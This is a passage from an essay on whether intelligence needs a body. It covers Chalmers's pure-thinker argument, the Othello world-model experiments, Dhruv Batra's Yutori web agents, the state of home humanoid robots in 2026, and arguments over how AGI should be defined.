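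The theory that every concept is partly made of sensory experience is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". The theory that thoughts get their content from a thinker's surroundings may be true of thoughts about water, but it is hard to see why it must be true of thoughts about addition. He responds similarly to theories that tie thinking to the body or to movement. The evidence suggests that *some* thinking depends on these things, but ruling out a pure thinker would require that *all* thinking does.

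Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp what "red", "painful" or "dancing" means or know how to ride a bicycle, and that it might understand space only as mathematics. Adding text would help a great deal. A system that reads about Barack Obama can think about him, because the word "Obama" reaches it through a chain of people that leads back to him. Most people who have thoughts about Obama got them in a similar way, from conversation or the news.

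This is a strong reply to the claim that thought without senses is impossible. It is a weaker reply to the developmental claim, because Chalmers starts with a pure thinker who can already think. He thinks it very likely that a person born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think, given normal biology and today's medicine. His argument doesn't settle whether a machine could *learn* to think from text. He claims only that language models' lack of senses doesn't show that they don't think.

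### Board positions from lists of moves

Experiments can partly answer whether a system can learn about a world it has never perceived. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model received only lists of moves, such as "A4", and had to predict a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. The training games that later researchers describe consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no strategy for the model to copy.

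To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the discs' positions and current colours. The model turned out to track both. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a weighted sum of the network's internal activity is enough to determine the state of a square. A weighted sum can add much less information of its own than the decoder that drew floor plans from the blind agents' memories, which could fill in walls missing from those memories. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) re-examines the question with a range of language models and new ways of reading their internal states.

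These experiments come close to the one missing from the work on blind agents. Wijmans and colleagues showed that a map can form in a network that learns by acting. The Othello model learned from moves it had not chosen, and it still formed something like a map. So a network can build an internal picture of a world without choosing its own actions, at least when the world is this small. Othello is an unusually easy case because the list of moves fully determines the board, and no written description of a kitchen is nearly as complete.

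*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) extends the search for such representations to the real world. Chalmers also cites studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The two kinds arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern. He adds that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardised tests as the version that also took images.

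This can be reconciled with *OpenEQA*, where spatial questions were among the models' worst. Text can teach a model how left, right and behind relate to each other, but knowing which room is behind a particular couch requires information about the room. A system that cannot extract that information from a video lacks a perceptual skill, whatever else it may understand.

### The bodies behind the text

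A defender of the developmental claim can again reply that the text came from people with bodies. Writers have seen colours and walked through cities, and their sentences preserve some of what they learned. The psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan argued in 2009 that language encodes geographical information. If a model's internal map comes from such patterns in language, it derives indirectly from what people learned by travelling. Chalmers agrees that this is an indirect form of sensory grounding.

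I find the reply convincing, but accepting it means giving up most of the developmental claim, because it requires only that somebody had a body, not that the machine has one. A child who learns about volcanoes from a book depends on other people's experience too. The reply does support a warning that a system that learns only from text can learn little about things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

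Some researchers still think that a body, or a substitute for one, would improve the models. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reported on a paper in *Neuron* by a team of neuroscientists led from the University of Southern California, who want the next generation of AI to have a sense of embodiment so that it reasons better and is safer. This is an argument that embodiment is useful, and it can be right even if embodiment isn't necessary.

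The claim that general intelligence requires a body has become much harder to defend. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. If a system without a body can contribute to such a proof and still "never be truly intelligent", the word "truly" must refer to something other than reasoning. But the senses should matter less in mathematics than in any other subject, which is why Chalmers began his own thought experiment with prime numbers. The proof provides little evidence about whether the same system could understand a kitchen well enough to work in one.

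The leading models of 2026 learn from images as well as text. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers pointed out that models trained on images have some sensory grounding, and that those that control robots also have some bodily grounding. Developers also use reinforcement learning. A model attempts a mathematical problem or a piece of code, a checker marks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model acts and gets feedback, much as the agents in Habitat did, except that its surroundings consist of symbols.

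The success of these models therefore counts against the developmental claim more clearly than against the interaction claim. A direct test of the interaction claim would need a model that was equally good at mathematics but had learned only by predicting recorded data. The Othello model learned that way, but tracking 64 squares is a much simpler task than proving theorems.

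## 2024 to 2026: web agents and the meaning of general intelligence

In mid-2024, two of Batra's colleagues at Meta, Devi Parikh and Abhishek Das, left to start Yutori. Batra followed a couple of months later. He is married to Parikh and supervised the doctorate of Das, the first author of *Embodied Question Answering*. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you* that investors had put $15 million into the company. Its first product, Scouts, is a team of agents that watch the web for something a user wants, such as a free tennis court on Monday mornings, and email the user when it appears.

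The week after a computer vision conference in October 2025, Batra explained on The Product Manager, a podcast from CPO Club, why he had not founded a robotics company instead. He said the problems facing home robots were still "decades ahead of us", and compared them with those of self-driving cars. In 2004 DARPA, a US defence research agency, held a desert race for driverless cars, and none finished. Several finished in 2005, but people in San Francisco could not order a driverless taxi from Waymo until 2023 or 2024.

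Software developers can try out a change and correct it much faster. By then, other companies had also released vision-language models, which take both images and text, for anyone to download. A small company could adapt one of these to operate a browser without paying to train its own from scratch. According to Chain of Thought, the first version of Yutori's model, Navigator, started from the Chinese model Qwen3-VL.

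These reasons concern timing and money, and someone could accept them all while holding any view about whether intelligence needs a body.

### Home robots in late 2026

Yutori has a commercial interest in the idea that digital assistants will arrive before physical ones. But Batra was already pessimistic about home robots in 2023, when he still led a robotics team, so the business does not explain his forecast.

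The best-known American humanoid robots are running late. When 1X launched its $20,000 humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the robot had done none of the tasks on its own in a journalist's test. By July 2026, Neo had hands that could sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that it still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for chores. At the end of November, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) listed no confirmed customer deliveries of Neo. Tesla has postponed deliveries of its Optimus robot to late 2027, and Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk blamed the hands, durability and AI.

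People can already pay for a robot to clean their homes if they accept human help. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described a San Francisco pilot in which Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for humanoids that vacuum, wipe counters and take out the rubbish while technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise remotely. The robot can't climb stairs, and a person usually tells it where to vacuum. In Shenzhen, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention* (2026), the robot comes with a professional cleaner, who does whatever needs judgement. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, reported that 100 SeeLight S1 robots had entered household testing. In a model apartment, one of them served bread and reheated fried chicken in under eight minutes.

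Modern Robotics & A.I. cites an estimate that robot makers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, but most went to factories, laboratories and schools.

"Decades" now looks somewhat too pessimistic for a robot that cleans well. The experts in the CBS News report expected robots to need at least five or ten years to do housework reliably, and even the sceptic among them, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, said another decade. Tau hopes to phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029. Batra's 2023 prediction that home robots would not be widespread within a decade could still prove right or wrong, and nothing so far refutes his estimate of thirty years for a general-purpose robot.

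Self-driving cars are only one case, and the estimate depends on the starting date. If Spot's tidying in 2023 corresponds to the desert race of 2005, the same interval leads to about 2042. A robot that drops a sock does less damage than a car that misses a red light, which might shorten the wait. But Goldberg warned that humanoids are heavy, can fall over and may thrash about as they get up, so they should not be near a small child.

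### What carried over from robotics

Batra describes both operating a website and steering a robot as sequences of decisions. A web agent looks at a page, clicks or types, looks at the result and acts again. An early mistake can put it on the wrong page, where its next actions will be wrong too unless it corrects course, as a car must after drifting out of its lane.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of completing a 40-step task is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. At 95% per step, it is about 13%. When the task fails, the agent also has to work out which of the 40 actions caused the failure, a problem Batra raised in his 2019 lecture on embodied agents.

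A web agent that misreads a page can load it again, but it may be unable to undo submitting the wrong form or buying the wrong ticket. Scouts therefore began as a product that only reads. Batra wanted agents to practise actions with consequences in replicas of websites. In Stack Overflow's *AI agents for your digital chores*, another interview from October 2025, he compared these replicas to the simulators in which robots learn without damaging themselves or hurting anyone.

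By 2026 he had qualified this advice. He said on Chain of Thought that a coding agent can copy the look of a website but can't see the software that determines, for example, which results a search returns, so the copy will behave differently from the original. Habitat had a similar fault when it let agents slide along walls.

Yutori therefore also trains its agents on live websites, where it needs a way to grade their work. One of its methods relies on sites that record a shopper's choices in the page address. If the task is to show only size 9 shoes, selecting the right filter may add "size=9" to the address. A program then checks the address and rewards the agent, which can't use the address as a shortcut because it sees only the screen. Habitat's simulator likewise based its reward on a floor plan that the agent never saw.

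The method suits actions that an agent can repeat without harm. Nobody would let an agent make a thousand real purchases to learn how to pay, so replica sites are probably still useful. Batra said that Navigator's training included synthetic and real sites.

Neither method yet covers very long tasks. Some Scouts run for months, and Batra said they can drift from the original request. Nobody has trained agents with rewards based on what they do over months.

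### The greyed-out time slot

On The Product Manager, Batra gave an example of what makes websites hard for machines. A restaurant's booking page shows some times in grey, and people know without being told that these are unavailable. Machines "may have read a lot of books", he said, but they have to interact with websites to understand what the grey means.

For example, the agent might click on a grey 6:30 and find that nothing happens, then click on a black 7:00 and see a form open. After many such pages, it could learn that grey predicts a failed click and that it should look for another time. The colour would then have a meaning because of what the agent can and can't do. The babies with the transparent buckets learned in a similar way.

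But the agent has no physical body. It needs only an environment that responds fairly consistently to its actions, and a website can provide that. The example therefore illustrates the interaction claim but doesn't support the claim that intelligence has to develop through a physical body.

It doesn't prove the interaction claim either. By Batra's account, people learn the convention from websites they have seen and from writing, and a machine could do the same. It might find the rule in a manual on web design, or infer it from recordings of people's clicks. Yutori tried recordings early on, hiring people to complete tasks while a browser extension logged what they did. It gave up because the approach didn't scale. That is a problem of cost, and it leaves open how much a model could learn from enough recordings.

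Acting does help when a convention is ambiguous. Some websites also use grey for options that nobody has selected yet. An agent that can click on a grey option will find out which kind it is, while an agent that only watches has to wait for someone else to click.

### Why look at the screen?

In his talk *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs* at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Batra (2026) gave examples of how a machine can go wrong when it reads the code behind a web page and ignores the colours.

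One was a shop that sells cubes of osmium, a metal. A drop-down list on its page shows sold-out options in grey. The page's HTML, the code that sets out its contents, lists the options but not their stock. The browser fetches the quantities separately, and another script greys out any option whose quantity is zero. A program that reads only the HTML will miss which options have sold out. It will also miss the final score on the NBA's website, which loads a moment after the rest of the page.

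Batra compared the browser to a game engine, which calculates a picture from many parts. He accepted that a program could in principle work out the picture from the code, but only by repeating the browser's work. He treated the pixels on the screen as the "source of truth" because website owners built their sites for people to look at.

This claim is about what works across millions of websites. Other sources sometimes hold more information than the screen. The osmium shop's data file, for example, gives the exact number of cubes in stock, which the screen doesn't show. But while a greyed-out option looks much the same on every site, an agent can use the file only if it knows that the file exists and what its labels mean, and the next shop will do things differently.

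More broadly, Batra argued that the most popular websites may soon offer APIs through which agents could request information directly, but that the rest won't. He showed a restaurant whose menu was a gallery of blurry images, and a school district that scans emailed requests for public records and puts them on Google Drive. Coding agents could build such organisations a new website, but somebody there would still have to decide to adopt it.

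The first version of Navigator, released in November 2025, worked entirely from screenshots and could only do what a person does, such as click, type and scroll. Its successor, Navigator n1.5, can also write JavaScript, a programming language that browsers run. To choose a date a year away, an agent limited to clicking may have to press "next" twelve times. The new model can write a short script instead, then check on the screen that the date is right, which leaves fewer steps that can go wrong. So Batra holds that machines need to see the web as people do, but he doesn't think they need to act on it in the same way.

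On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, human judges found that n1.5 got 8 of 300 tasks wrong, a success rate of about 97%. The tasks took roughly 30 to 50 steps each. An agent that never recovered from a mistake could reach that rate only by making about one mistake in 1,500 steps, so n1.5 has probably learned to correct some of its errors. Batra said the field should retire the benchmark and build a harder one. On NaviBench V2, a newer test that Yutori uses, the model's accuracy was 89.7%, according to the Chain of Thought host.

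Batra also compared n1.5 with two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both since superseded. Navigator scored slightly higher on a couple of browser benchmarks, but he called the difference statistical noise. Navigator's cost advantage was clearer, at about 80 cents per task against $2.30. On Chain of Thought he put the advantage higher, saying Navigator was four to five times cheaper and two to three times faster. These are a company's figures for its own product, although Batra had no commercial reason to play down its lead in accuracy.

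Specialised training thus seems to have made agents faster and cheaper. The general-purpose models did the tasks about as well, so an agent doesn't have to specialise in browsers to use them competently. But the developers of general models also use images and reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that an agent can learn to use a browser from text alone.

### Glasses, robots and browsers

On Chain of Thought, Batra connected the web agents to his work at Meta. He said robots and smart glasses share a "perception-action loop", in which a system perceives its surroundings, something happens as a result, and the system perceives the new situation. A browser agent runs the same kind of loop more slowly. It can look at one screenshot per action, whereas a robot may need 30 or 60 images a second.

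Unlike a robot, an assistant in a pair of glasses has no motors. If it detects that the wearer has thrown away an empty milk carton, it can order more milk, but the wearer has to put it in the fridge. The assistant can therefore help with physical tasks, and perhaps learn from how they turn out, without controlling a body of its own.

When he left Meta, Batra wrote that he was excited about a future in which an AI assistant mediates every interaction with the digital and physical world. He still holds to the physical part of that vision but chose to build web agents first.

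### Is AGI being redefined?

In the Stack Overflow interview, Batra said that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) had once been useful. In the 2010s, researchers in vision, language and robotics used separate methods, and building a program that played Go did not show anyone how to build a chatbot. Talk of AGI encouraged researchers to look for something more general.

But over the previous two or three years he had noticed "a certain sleight of hand" in how people defined AGI. They were excluding robotics and touch, and perhaps all of video understanding, until the term covered little more than what existing systems could do, mostly with language and code in digital settings. He called this an "opportunistic redefinition". He also said he did not consider language models a dead end, because he couldn't predict that far ahead.

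Batra explicitly makes this claim about what general intelligence means. He doesn't say that a machine needs a body to reason, or that language models will stop improving without one.

Batra's historical case is reasonable. He traces AI's original goal to the 1950s and describes it as an intelligent agent that can interact with the world and accomplish goals. Early AI researchers did work on robots, such as the Stanford Cart, as well as on theorem provers. But his description of the goal doesn't mention a body, and a web agent also interacts with a world and accomplishes goals. To exclude it, he needs the further premise that "the world" includes the physical one.

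Video is the weakest item on his list, and he hedged it with a "maybe". General-purpose models have since closed much of the gap with human performance on the recorded tours in *OpenEQA*. Robotics and touch remain good examples of what a purely digital definition of general intelligence leaves out.

Batra's complaint is also about motive, but his only evidence is his own impression, and he names no person or company that changed its definition. Someone might leave out robotics for an honest reason, such as wanting to forecast how AI will affect office work. The objection is stronger against anyone who announces AGI on the narrow definition and lets listeners assume the broad one.

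Defining AGI to include physical tasks leaves open whether systems without bodies can reach or exceed expert level in mathematics, programming or law. If the definition includes washing a greasy pan, a model that can't do that is not AGI, but it may still be able to prove new theorems.

Tan and Jaiswal try to close that gap. They accept that machines have matched people at many intellectual tasks without a body, but argue that *general* intelligence cannot emerge without one. They also anticipate the objection that AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning, and that movement belongs to robotics. They answer that the same logic could exclude vision and language too, leaving only the abstract reasoning that early AI researchers studied, which turned out to oversimplify the problem.

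They add that a plan depends on the body that will carry it out. A route is feasible only if the traveller fits under the beams and the floor can bear the weight. This shows that a planner needs information about that body, but not that the planner must have such a body itself. A dispatcher can keep a tall lorry away from a low bridge by knowing the heights of the lorry and the bridge.

Their definition of embodiment also weakens the conclusion. It covers engagement with a "physical or virtual environment" through sensing and movement, so an agent in Habitat could count as embodied. They ask for a robot that works for a long time in the real world only when they discuss what would convince people that a machine has AGI.

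People with paralysis pose a problem for any definition that requires physical performance. A person who can't move their arms can't wash a pan, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. The definitional claim is more plausible if it requires only that a system could learn to control a suitable body when given one.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes something close to that test. The company, which develops AI for robots, took on household challenges proposed by an outsider, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. It took a model already trained on a large amount of robot data and trained it further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. The model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A standard vision-language model given the same extra training but not the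 earlier robot data succeeded at none of the tasks, and on average got 9% of the way through them.

So a body and a few hours of data were not enough to turn that model's general knowledge into physical skill. Physical Intelligence says this is because web text conveys little about physical skills. The company doesn't name the standard model, and a stronger one might do better.

Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, goes further than Batra. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, Gordon (2025) quotes him as calling the constant visual correction involved in picking up a bottle or climbing stairs "the root reason for human general intelligence". Even if that is how people became intelligent, the Physical Intelligence result doesn't show that the same is true of machines, because the experiment measured physical skill and not whether the robot data improved the model's reasoning.
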